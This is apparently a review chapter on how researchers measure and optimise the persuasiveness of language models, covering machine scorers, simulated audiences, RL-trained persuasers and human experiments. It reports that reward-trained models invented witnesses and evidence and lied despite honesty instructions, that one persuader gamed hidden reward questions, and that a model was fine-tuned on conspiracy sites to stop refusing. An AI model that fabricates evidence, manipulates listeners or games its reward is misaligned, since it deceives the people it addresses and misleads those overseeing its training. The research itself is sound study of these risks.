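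Models are better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the results of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy, although experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were harder to predict. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated three experiments on foreign-policy decisions. For people deciding alone, the simulation correctly showed whether the effect was positive, negative or unclear in all three experiments. For people deciding in groups, it got the direction right in five of six comparisons. Predicting the direction helps a researcher decide which experiments to run, but it does little for the library team, whose 40 arguments all push in the same direction.

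### Telling a better argument from a worse one

Early tests of ranking used existing records of human judgment. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 833 political debates from a defunct website where readers had voted on which side argued more convincingly. GPT-4 matched the majority verdict in 60.5% of debates, about as often as individual voters did (60.7%). The open model Llama 2 matched it in only 24.9%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three possible answers (for, against and tie).

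Matching one voter is a low standard for a scorer, because a persuasion experiment averages over hundreds of readers to cancel out individual quirks. Picking the better debater is also different from predicting whose mind will change. When Rescala and colleagues asked which side a particular voter would take after reading a debate, GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time and crowd workers 39.9%. GPT-4 correctly predicted the side voters had taken before the debate 42.8% of the time. A conventional statistical model trained on voters' traits reached 58.3%, so those traits held useful information that GPT-4 did not use.

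In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues at Adobe (2025) built a much larger test from company tweets. Marketing departments often post two versions of the same message within a few weeks. The researchers gathered 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets in which one version had earned far more likes. The tweets in each pair were posted at most 45 days apart, usually by the same account. This holds the sender, audience and subject roughly constant, so wording and images explain more of the difference in likes. The researchers turned the pairs into a set of tasks called PersuasionBench and a tournament between models called PersuasionArena.

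General-purpose models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing when predicting which of two tweets had done better. GPT-4o was right 57.3% of the time, GPT-4 55.7% and Llama 3 70B 50.1%. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on 3 million tweets reached 78.8%, so the text evidently contained clues to a tweet's success that a specialised scorer could learn but general-purpose models failed to use. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model applies the same idea of a specialised scorer to conversations.

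The formula for the gain from best-of-k shows how much these percentages would matter in a search. If scores and true effects follow bell curves, a scorer that orders a share p of random pairs correctly has a correlation of ρ = sin(π × (p − 0.5)) with the true effects, with the angle in radians. For 12 candidates whose true effects have a spread of 2 pp, the gains are:

| Pairs in the right order | Correlation ρ | Expected gain over a random candidate |
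|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 pp |
| 57.3% | 0.23 | 0.7 pp |
| 72% | 0.64 | 2.1 pp |
| 78.8% | 0.79 | 2.6 pp |

Even these gains overstate the tweet scorers' ability. The two tweets in each pair differed widely in popularity, which makes them easier to rank than two arbitrary candidates. Also, a like shows that someone enjoyed a tweet, not that it changed their opinion.

Singh and colleagues conclude that models are much better at producing persuasive text than at predicting what persuades. Their evidence that models write persuasively comes mostly from a machine judge. In PersuasionArena, a specially trained model called the Oracle compared model-written tweets with each other and with the original human ones. The paper's figures for GPT-4o against the best human marketer conflict. GPT-4o lost only 36% of the time according to the abstract, but the human had a 64% chance of winning according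 to the introduction.

The detailed results support the introduction. A 64% chance of winning equals a lead of about 100 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. At improving tweets, the researchers' own trained model was about 50 Elo points ahead of GPT-4o. If GPT-4o had been 100 points ahead of the human tweets, the trained model would have been about 150 ahead and won about 70% of contests against them. But it outperformed them on only a few tasks. So GPT-4o won about 36% of the time. The "best human marketer" was only the more popular of two real tweets. The Oracle had also learned from the test tweets and their likes, which may have favoured the humans.

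In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) had language models rewrite short texts to sound more or less persuasive, then asked several people to compare the language of each original with its rewrite. They used the resulting dataset, Persuasive-Pairs, to train a scorer that can rate new texts without further human judgments. With it, they found that giving Llama 3 a different persona makes its language markedly more or less persuasive, even when the model only has to paraphrase. However, the annotators judged the language and did not report whether their own opinions changed, so a text may score highly without changing readers' views.

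Later tests use newer models but often still measure how people judge a message, not whether it persuades them. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive and compared their answers with a model's. The model matched the human majority in 72% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. Comparing those figures overstates the model's advantage, because a majority is more predictable than one person. On average, about 65% of the annotators were in the majority, so the model did somewhat better than a typical annotator. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), models given a smoker's profile predicted how that person would rate messages about quitting. The best versions chose the exact rating 45% to 49% of the time and got its general direction right in 66% to 75% of cases. These ratings don't measure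 whether the messages help anyone stop smoking.

The closest of these tests to real persuasion uses ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. They showed eight models each reply separately and told them to act as the original poster and decide whether it had changed their view. Agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model tested, scored highest. Because half the replies had succeeded, its kappa of 0.178 means it was right about 59% of the time.

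Part of this disagreement is noise. Each label records one person's reaction, and a reply that failed with the poster might have convinced most other readers. Even a scorer that perfectly predicted every reply's average effect would make many mistakes. The noise matters less when Chen, Chen and Li pool thousands of replies to see which features are associated with success. Long replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. Replies that introduced words absent from the original post were more likely to succeed with people but less likely to succeed with models. Purely emotional replies succeeded 42% of the time with people and 24% with models, although there were only about 60 of them. Appeals to credibility, such as personal experience or expertise, helped more with models.

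The instruction also mattered. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight rejected more arguments. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate of wrongly reporting a changed mind fell from 38% of all cases to 9%, while its rate of wrongly reporting an unchanged mind rose from 8% to 38%. A team using such a model to estimate an average effect could therefore get a high or a low figure from the same arguments, depending on how it worded the question.

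These weak results are compatible with the correlation of 0.85 for whole experiments. Those experiments covered many subjects, and a scorer can do better across subjects than within one, as Landesberg found with chatbot requests. Ashokkumar and colleagues provide a closer test with 15 megastudies, which are experiments that compare many treatments for the same outcome. GPT-4's correlations were lower there, but still comparable to those of experts' pooled forecasts.

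Experts are not an easy alternative, however. Singh and colleagues examined more than 1,000 advertisements on which a large company had spent over $10 million, and found no significant correlation between the marketers' budget for an advertisement and its number of views, clicks or purchases relative to cost. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that combining model and human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that the two make different errors. Even imperfect rankings can help people with bad intentions. Bickley notes that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination posts could still help someone choose the most effective ones from an existing collection.

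### Simulated listeners with explicit beliefs

Testing a conversation takes a simulated audience that can reply, usually a language model told to play someone with a given view. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, instead keep the simulated person's beliefs outside the language model, in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked beliefs in which each has a probability, and a change in one alters the others. Their simulator works as follows:

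1. Before the conversation, the researchers build a small network for the claim. For the claim that social media make people stupid, one related belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. The 27 networks have between three and four such beliefs on average. Each simulated person also gets a starting opinion and is most responsive to logic, emotion or authority.
2. When the persuader sends a message, a language model splits it into separate claims. It records which beliefs each claim bears on, in which direction and how strongly, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
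3. The program raises or lowers the probability of those beliefs a little. The push is larger for a more relevant claim and for one in the style to which the simulated person responds. The belief in the main claim changes with the rest of the network.
4. A language model writes the simulated person's reply from the updated beliefs and the conversation so far.

A persuader might tell a simulated resident that half the town works from Monday to Saturday, then describe a nurse who has never been able to visit the library. The program treats these as two claims. A resident who responds to logic changes their opinion mainly because of the statistic, and one who responds to emotion does so mainly because of the nurse.

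Moore and colleagues had GPT-5 talk to real people, who rated their agreement after every message. Their main analysis covers 171 people, including a control group who discussed unrelated topics. Opinions moved more than in the control group among the 32 people who typed about standard debating claims, the 106 who discussed a decision of their own and the 24 who spoke aloud. When the researchers grouped people by how their opinions developed, they found 44 who had moved by only 4 points on average and another 40 who had moved by 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then partway back. An average effect of about 20 points would describe neither group.

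The evidence that the simulator behaves like these people is weaker. When GPT-5.4 rated transcripts for human likeness out of 100, the simulator scored 81, real people 80 and an ordinary role-playing model 65. These ratings are weak evidence because it is unclear whether a model can judge how people respond to persuasion. Moore and colleagues also started each simulator with a real person's beliefs and compared the outcome with that of another person who had started in a similar position. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the belief network, 0.145 for ordinary role-play and 0.151 when one real person was used to predict another. The test used a single claim, and the researchers treat it as a pilot.

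Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, start from equations that psychologists and economists use to describe how people change their beliefs. In their persuasion games, a prosecutor reveals evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey, and a language model playing the court reports how likely it thinks the defendant is to be guilty. The researchers tell the model which equation to follow. One of the most flexible is Grether's model, which for two possibilities becomes

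new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β.

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if they are innocent. With α = β = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for rational updating. A β below 1 means the court reacts too little to evidence, and an α below 1 means it gives too little weight to what it believed before.

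Take the judge from the Bayesian persuasion example, who starts with a 0.3 belief in guilt and convicts at 0.5. Suppose a witness's statement is 3.5 times more likely if the defendant is guilty:

| How the judge updates | Belief in guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.60 | Convict |
| Moves only halfway to the Bayesian answer | 0.45 | Acquit |
| Grether's model with β = 0.5 | 0.44 | Acquit |
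| Grether's model with α = 0.5 | 0.70 | Convict |

Cheng and colleagues also use a rule for motivated reasoning, under which the court weighs accuracy against the comfort of staying close to its old belief. Large models could follow all these rules from written instructions, but small ones needed training, which cut their error by 26.5% on versions of the rules that the training had not included. Without instructions, the large models stayed fairly close to Bayes' rule, so a simulated audience that is given no instructions may follow it more closely than a human audience does.

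The 26.5% measures how closely the models followed the equations. It doesn't show how well the equations describe the people a persuader will meet. The approach can help show whether an argument works only on one kind of listener. To predict an average effect, researchers would also need to know how many real people update their beliefs in each way.

### Arguments chosen to please the scorer

Moore and colleagues tested a persuader that gave no reasons and only repeated, at every turn, that the claim was true or false. Simulated people without a belief network moved more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments, so a search that used them as its audience would soon favor repetition over arguments. On a claim about internet censorship, one simulated person moved by less than 1 point in a conversation with GPT-5 and by 89 points in response to bare repetition.

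The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked best. Moore and colleagues entered five advanced language models and the repeating program in the same contest. The repeating program came second of six against ordinary role-play and first against a role-playing model whose instructions included the belief network. It came last against the full simulator, which calculates each change of belief. The three results differ, so at least two of these simulated audiences must misrepresent people. The repeating program gives no reasons, so its last place counts in favour of the full simulator, but that result doesn't show that the simulator ranks five competent persuaders correctly.

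Adding more judges gives little protection if they make the same mistakes. In the ChangeMyView test, the eight models came from several companies and countries, yet they agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. If a second model also scores a winning argument highly, it may therefore be repeating the first model's mistake. The eight models gave too much weight to credibility and too little to new ideas, so a long search for arguments they rate highly would probably favour those that cite experts and stay close to what the reader has already said. People may respond differently. Heavier use of appeals to authority went with less persuasion among Moore and colleagues' 32 participants in the standard typed conversations, and in 750 debates from an earlier experiment, although neither result shows cause and effect.

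Models may also be poor judges of their own work. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) had language models rewrite news to make it more acceptable to readers from the other political side. The rewriting helped, but less than the models estimated. In a generate-and-test loop, the same model often writes and scores the arguments, so this error would inflate its estimate of how persuasive it is.

A machine-scored search could still work on people despite this evidence. Moore and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether persuaders that do well against simulators also do well against humans, and Cheng and colleagues tested their trained persuaders on another language model. Until someone tests the winners on people, a machine-scored search doesn't give even a lower bound on human persuasion. If a simulated audience moves by 30 points, real readers might move by 15 points or not at all.

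Machine scores are more useful when combined with human ones. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) calls simulated respondents unreliable substitutes for people, and studies how to use their predictions alongside human data. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated answers sometimes improved estimates from a human sample in which some groups were overrepresented.

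The simplest way to combine a machine judge with people in a search is to let the judge discard the arguments it rates lowest. If the library team's judge keeps ten of the 40 arguments and people score only those, the cost falls from £18,000 to £4,500. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a judge with a correlation of 0.3 would keep the best argument about half the time, and one with a correlation of 0.6 would keep it more than three-quarters of the time. Picking ten at random would keep it a quarter of the time. The team would also need to show readers a few rejected arguments to find out which kind of judge it has.

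## Searching and training against simulated audiences

With a simulated audience, a team can run the generate-and-test loop for many rounds without recruiting anyone. The library team could run a program overnight to write arguments, test them on simulated residents and base each new batch on the most persuasive arguments from the last. Some researchers leave the model unchanged and search for better instructions to give it. Others train the model, adjusting its internal settings to make it more likely to write arguments like the successful ones.

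### Evolving instructions through tournaments

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, searched for instructions that help a model win debates. Their method, DebateQD, works like selective breeding. It starts with 35 short instructions in seven families, such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One tells the model to use statistics, one to flatter its opponent and one simply to lie. Each generation has five steps:

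1. Two copies of a model read a short story and argue for opposite answers to a question about it, each following a different instruction.
2. Another model, with no special training, acts as judge. It reads the debate but not the story, and decides which answer is right.
3. Each pair of instructions debates four times, so that both get to defend the correct and the incorrect answer and to speak first and second.
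4. The program pairs instructions with similar records, as in a chess tournament, and calculates an Elo rating for each.
5. It discards the lower-rated half of each family, and a model writes new variations on the survivors.

Selecting within families keeps the population varied, so there is more to select from. After 20 generations, the evolved instructions had an average rating of 544, compared with 412 for the same number of instructions that a model wrote without selection. If the two ratings are on the same scale, a 132-point lead means winning about 68% of debates.

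The length of the search also affected which kind of instruction performed best. In the run that Reedi and colleagues describe in most detail, the rationality family led for most of the 20 generations, but the deception family overtook it in the last two. A team that stopped after 15 generations would have concluded that sound reasoning works best on this judge.

The "generalization" in the paper's title refers to how well the judge's accuracy on the questions used in a search holds up on new questions. Reedi and colleagues ran a second search that rewarded instructions for helping the judge find the correct answer, then compared the drop in accuracy after each search. The drop was smaller after the search for persuasion in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions, by up to 14 percentage points. This was partly because the search for truth often did better on its own questions,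 of which there were sometimes only three. The result is about a machine judge's accuracy on reading questions and doesn't show that the evolved arguments would persuade a new audience.

In one run, higher-rated instructions also led the judge to the correct answer more often, with a correlation of 0.89. Including a family of deliberately bad instructions, for which the program kept the losers, probably raised that figure. The debate format also matters because both debaters followed the same instruction when Reedi and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy, so the correct answer always had an equally skilled advocate. Someone who reads a one-sided argument about the library hears from no such advocate.

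### Rewarding a model for moving its listener

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the library team's model would hold four conversations with the same simulated resident. Suppose they move the resident by 2, 4, 4 and 10 points. The average is 5, so the training makes the replies in the fourth conversation more likely and those in the other three less likely. The program repeats this with many other residents, while a penalty keeps the model's writing from changing too much.

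Cheng and You trained a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable settings) to argue for about 2,700 claims from debate collections. The simulated listener was a larger Llama model, which reported its opinion on a scale from 1 to 7. They used GRPO and an older method called PPO, then tested the trained persuaders on two listeners that had played no part in the training. These are the average changes in opinion after three rounds of conversation:

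| Simulated listener | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Training also made the persuader more effective with unfamiliar listeners, so it had not merely learned the quirks of one model. But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. Even before training, the persuader moved Mistral six times as far as Llama. Researchers cannot correct for this by treating some listeners as generally harder to persuade, because the order changes with the persuader. The small persuader moved Llama less than Qwen, while DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, moved Llama more than Qwen (1.27 points against 1.06). These figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how far people would move.

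Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read transcripts in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to persuade a simulated listener, and to judge whether the listener had changed its opinion in a reasonable way. They did not measure whether the trained model's arguments changed anyone's mind.

Training a model against several kinds of simulated listener can make it more persuasive than training it against one. Cheng and colleagues trained small models as prosecutors against a mixture of simulated courts that updated their beliefs by different rules. These prosecutors changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than prosecutors trained only against Bayesian courts, even when the court was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Examples suggest that they learned to stress causal links, answer objections in advance and use weak evidence more carefully.

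Cheng and colleagues also compared their simulated courts with real ones. They used the verdicts in 56,623 Old Bailey cases to estimate how the judge in each session weighed evidence against prior belief. Stronger models given these estimates matched the real verdicts more often than models given a description of a judge's persona, by roughly 5% to 9%. This supports the simulated courts as models of historical judges, but the trained prosecutors never argued before a real person.

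A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which replies affected the outcome. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, therefore measured the simulated listener's attitude after every reply. They asked it three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had become more open to the proposal, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. The persuader never saw these questions. The reward for each reply was half the change in the average of P(yes) − P(no). If the average P(yes) rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and P(no) falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the difference goes from −0.2 to +0.4, and the reward is 0.3. The persuader also received a larger reward at the end, which depended mainly on whether the listener accepted the proposal.

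The simulated listeners had hidden reasons for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with both kinds of reward won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% when trained with only the final reward. It learned to ask about the listener's concerns first, then offer a specific plan and ask for a commitment. It also outperformed the untrained models when tested with two unfamiliar listeners, although its success rate was 45% with one and 75% with the other.

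However, when Liu and colleagues doubled the weight on the hidden questions, full acceptance fell to 30%, even though the listener's final answers to those questions were just as favourable. The persuader had learned to make the listener report being persuaded without getting it to agree. Theory predicts this kind of over-optimisation when a search relies on an imperfect score.

### Learning from winning and losing arguments

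Preference training is a simpler method. Researchers collect pairs of responses to the same request, mark the more successful one in each pair, and train the model to make the marked response more likely relative to the other. The model doesn't need to hold new conversations during training.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, used this method to teach models which psychological strategy to choose. The task was to convince another language model of a false fact, for instance that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris rather than Munich. The researchers generated arguments with 11 strategies, including flattery, repetition, appeals to authority and "fluency", which means making a claim easy to take in. They trained three models on pairs in which one argument had succeeded and the other had failed, then tested them on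 1,919 other facts. The table shows how often the listener accepted the false fact:

| Persuader | Untrained, free choice of strategy | Trained, free choice of strategy | Untrained, told to use fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.4% | 40.8% | 53.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 68.1% | 69.6% | 76.1% |

Training had mixed results in Ju and colleagues' study, although they conclude that it significantly improved the models' success. Llama improved under every instruction tested, and Falcon under all but one, while Qwen got worse under eight of twelve. When the models chose their own strategy, which was the purpose of the training, the gains for Llama and Falcon were small enough to be due to chance. A single instruction to use fluency helped all three much more. Researchers looking for an upper limit on persuasiveness should therefore try simple instructions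 before training.

The study in this group that tested its models on people did not use a simulated audience. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a Llama model on the arguments and human ratings from Anthropic's 2024 study. They began with a version that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests, and trained it in three stages:

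1. They trained it on conspiracy websites, because it still refused to write persuasively.
2. They trained it to imitate the arguments in Anthropic's collection.
3. They used preference training on pairs of arguments for the same claim, in which one had moved its reader over two points further than the other.

Each of 835 American participants then read texts on ten political issues. One group read neutral texts, and each of the others read texts from one model, tailored to their personal details. The average changes on the study's agreement scale were:

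| Source of the texts | Average change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model after stage 1 | 0.103 |
| Model after stage 2 | 0.178 |
| Model after stage 3 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4, without extra training | 0.055 |

Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments more than doubled its effect relative to the neutral text, from 0.05 to 0.12. Preference training produced no detectable further gain, but the study was too small to rule out a useful one. The 95% confidence interval for the extra change runs from about −0.05 to 0.06, which includes gains nearly as large as the 0.08 that the second stage had added. The training pairs were also weak. Each score came from one reader's ratings, so many arguments probably "won" because their reader was easier to persuade.

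GPT-4 had instructions to persuade and the same personal details as the other models, yet on average it did no better than neutral text. In a further analysis in the same paper, however, GPT-4 did better than the neutral text in each of the groups with low, medium and high initial agreement. These results are hard to reconcile, so the comparison with GPT-4 deserves little weight.

### Invented evidence in historical trials

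None of these results shows how a model becomes more persuasive, and in particular whether it starts to lie. Lying is hard to detect when a model can draw on anything it has learned. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by using the Old Bailey trials. The model playing the prosecutor receives a fixed list of evidence, so any witness or document it cites that isn't in the case material is made up.

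Each game lasts three turns. After each of the prosecutor's messages, a second model, playing the juror, replies and reports the probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5. A stubborn one starts at 0.1, with instructions to demand overwhelming evidence. Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 trials and tested them on another 100. The reward for each game was

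final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score.

The format score only rewarded the model for laying out its reasoning and argument correctly. The prompt instructed the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward did not depend on honesty.

Before training, Qwen3-4B shifted the stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 on average and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both shifted it by 0.86, close to the maximum possible shift of 0.9. By Bayes' rule, moving a belief from 0.1 to 0.59, Qwen3-4B's average result before training, takes evidence that is 13 times more likely if the defendant is guilty than if they are innocent. Moving it to 0.96, the average for both models after training, takes evidence that is 216 times more likely. The training didn't change the evidence in the files, so the extra strength came from how the models selected it, presented it and added to it.

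After training, the number of invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained Qwen3-4B cited a handwritten note that didn't exist and surveillance video from a pub, although the Old Bailey records end in 1913. It also told the juror that the probability of guilt was now over 90%. Models lied more after training against harder audiences. Qwen3-4B used false information in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all of them after training against the stubborn one.

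The habit carried over to tasks outside the training. When Qwen3-8B played a seller describing a house or a nutritionist advising a patient, it invented more than twice as many claims as before. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern in models optimised for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were told to stay truthful.

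The juror in Wei and colleagues' games was unusually easy to deceive. Its instructions said that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that whatever the prosecutor revealed "is always true". In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge can trust the prosecutor's report because the law requires it to be honest. The juror was told to trust the prosecutor in the same way, but nothing in the game enforced honesty, so the prosecutor could easily earn a reward by inventing evidence.

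Techniques that don't require lying were also associated with success. Wei and colleagues had a language model label the techniques used in 8,800 games, then removed the average differences between cases and between experimental set-ups. Misrepresentation, invented evidence and dictating the juror's belief were among the techniques most strongly associated with a guilty verdict, but logical argument and anchoring (setting an early point of reference) were also associated with larger shifts. These correlations don't prove that any technique caused the shifts, but they suggest that a model could have earned much of the reward honestly.

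### How the researchers counted fabrications

Wei and colleagues found that a language model could not reliably spot fabrications when simply asked to look for them, so they gave it a more detailed task. The model received the prosecutor's arguments, the background to the case and a numbered list of the real evidence. It had to match each argument to the evidence it used, then list any specific fact, such as a named person, object, document, date or number, that appeared in neither the background nor the evidence. Unjustified conclusions, exaggerations of real evidence and doubtful cases did not count as fabrications.

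Doctoral students in computer science reviewed the model's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. This supports the method but doesn't fully validate the main result. The students saw the model's verdicts before giving their own, which may have influenced them. They also checked only whether each forbidden technique appeared in a game, and didn't count the claims the prosecutor had invented. None of the 30 games came from the models trained only to shift belief, which fabricated the most.

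The total number of forbidden techniques depends on how strict the list is. Wei and colleagues class 11 of their 42 techniques as misaligned and the other 31 as acceptable. The acceptable ones include time pressure and appeals to fear or guilt, although Akbulut and colleagues treat appeals to fear and guilt as manipulative.

### Deception or hallucination

Wei and colleagues distinguish deception, in which a model knowingly invents evidence, from hallucination, in which it mistakes its invention for part of the record. To tell the two apart, they collected invented claims from the models at three stages of training and asked the models whether each claim was true. In one version, the model was given only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, it was returned to the trial just before the claim had appeared, and the judge interrupted with a question that it had to answer truthfully.

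If a model correctly rejects a claim that it made in court, this points to deception. If it accepts the claim, this points to hallucination. The results suggest that both occur:

- Inventions from later in training were easier to recognise as false.
- Models from later in training were worse at recognising the same inventions.
- Models made more mistakes when they were back in the trial.

Wei and colleagues interpret the third result as evidence that pressure increases hallucination. But a model that lies to the juror might also lie when the judge questions it, so a wrong answer during the trial doesn't prove that the model was mistaken. The version outside the trial is better evidence because the model has less reason to keep lying there.

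### Which remedies worked

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the models which techniques were allowed and which were forbidden. They also trained some models on 614 honest arguments before reinforcement learning. Both measures reduced the use of forbidden techniques at first, but the effect faded as the models learned what earned a reward. Sometimes a model correctly listed the forbidden techniques in its reasoning and then used them anyway.

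Training the models to recognise fabrications didn't help much either. They became almost perfectly accurate at it, yet used forbidden techniques about as often as before. Hallucination alone therefore can't explain the behaviour, since a model that can recognise a fabrication can avoid it.

Changing the reward had a larger effect. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden technique that appeared in a game, as much as the model would gain by raising the juror's belief by 30 percentage points. All the models in this test also had the list of rules in their prompt. These are the changes over 200 training steps:

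| Preparation before the penalty | Model | Forbidden techniques per game | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen3-4B | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| None | Qwen3-8B | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-4B | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-8B | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Combining rules, honest examples and a penalty gave the best trade-off, about as good as that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, which are more advanced OpenAI models. Examples written by the small models themselves gave little lasting benefit, so the examples seem to have needed to come from a better persuader. The trained models were still much less persuasive than those trained without a penalty, which had raised the belief shift by 76% for Qwen3-4B and 132% for Qwen3-8B.

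The penalty reduced coercive techniques, such as dictating the verdict, more than it reduced distortion of the facts, possibly because it applied only once per technique. A prosecutor who had invented one witness could invent five more without further penalty. A penalty for each false claim might work better. The same language model supplied the penalties and measured the results, so the trained models may partly have learned to avoid detection. This is less of a concern because half of the checkpoints that the students reviewed came from training with the penalty.

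### Whether the gains carry over to people

None of the studies that optimised a persuader against language models then tested it on people. Wei and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both leave open whether their results would carry over to people. Success with simulated listeners that the persuader wasn't optimised against is only weak evidence that they would, because language models tend to share the same errors. The shift of 0.86 is close to the limit, but only for one simulated juror.

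Some of the tactics the models learned, such as asking about someone's concerns and answering their objections, are familiar methods of human persuasion and so are more likely to work on people. Inventing evidence is more doubtful, since telling models to make things up did not make them significantly more persuasive to people in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. A model that relies heavily on fabrication to persuade simulated audiences could therefore lose much of its advantage with human ones.

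A direct test would not be expensive. If a tenth of Qwen3-4B's simulated gain of 37 points carried over to people, the trained and untrained models would differ by about 4 percentage points. With the same assumptions as in the library example, detecting this difference would take about 220 people per group. At £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation, the test would cost about £1,200 before platform fees.

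Human feedback could also replace the simulated listener during training. Dalmiere and colleagues did this with existing ratings, and Hackenburg and colleagues did it on a much larger scale with their reward model. A full loop would also train the model again on the reactions of each new group of participants. Each round would be slower and more expensive than a simulation because it would need new people, but it would include a held-out test.

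It would also help to know whether people given the same incentive behave like the trained models. Moore and colleagues offered human persuaders a dollar for every 20 percentage points by which they moved another participant's belief, up to five dollars. This is close to the reward that Wei and colleagues gave their models. Researchers could give such persuaders a fixed list of evidence and count how many facts they invent when they are paid only for changing beliefs.

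## Single written arguments tested on human readers

The simplest way to test a candidate argument on people is to have them read it once and then ask what they think. Every reader sees the same text and nobody can reply, so researchers can prepare the arguments in advance and show them to thousands of people at once. They have used this design to compare models with human writers, larger models with smaller ones, and one way of arguing with another.

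### Anthropic's 2024 study

Anthropic's researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to hold firm views, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. For each topic they wrote a supporting and an opposing claim, 56 in all, including one that emotional AI companions should be regulated. Earlier experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had covered only about six issues each, most of them more divisive.

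Three people wrote an argument of about 250 words for each claim, knowing that the most persuasive author would earn a bonus. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length under four different instructions:

- make a compelling case to someone who is undecided, sceptical or opposed;
- write as an expert persuader, mixing appeals to emotion, logic and credibility;
- use convincing logical reasoning;
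- be as convincing as possible, with freedom to invent facts, statistics and sources.

For each argument, three readers rated their support for the claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading the argument, and its score was the average change in their ratings. The study had 3,832 participants.

Newer models scored higher than older ones, both among the small, cheap models (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku) and among the large ones (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus). The human arguments had the highest average, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant. Most readers either didn't change their rating or raised it by one point.

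With only three readers per argument, the study could rank models but not individual arguments. Suppose each model wrote one argument per claim and instruction, and the changes in readers' ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point. A model's average, based on 672 ratings, would then have a standard error of about 0.04 points, while a single argument's score would have a standard error of 0.58. A generate-and-test loop that selected arguments by these scores would mostly select ones that scored well by chance.

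Arguments were most persuasive overall when the instructions allowed the model to make up information, and logical reasoning and evidence worked better than rhetorical or emotional language. Anthropic suggests that readers may not check the claims they read. In later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where people conversed with the model, letting it make up information gave no significant advantage, perhaps because people in a conversation can ask where a statistic came from.

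When models scored the arguments in place of readers, their scores tracked human scores poorly. Anthropic suspects that the models lacked the social understanding the task requires, in addition to having the biases mentioned earlier.

All five models are now several generations old, so their scores are of historical interest. The trend across generations doesn't show what made the newer models more persuasive, since they differed from the older ones in size, training data and post-training. The study's lasting contributions are its design, which many later experiments share, and its public dataset, which Dalmiere and colleagues used to train their persuaders.

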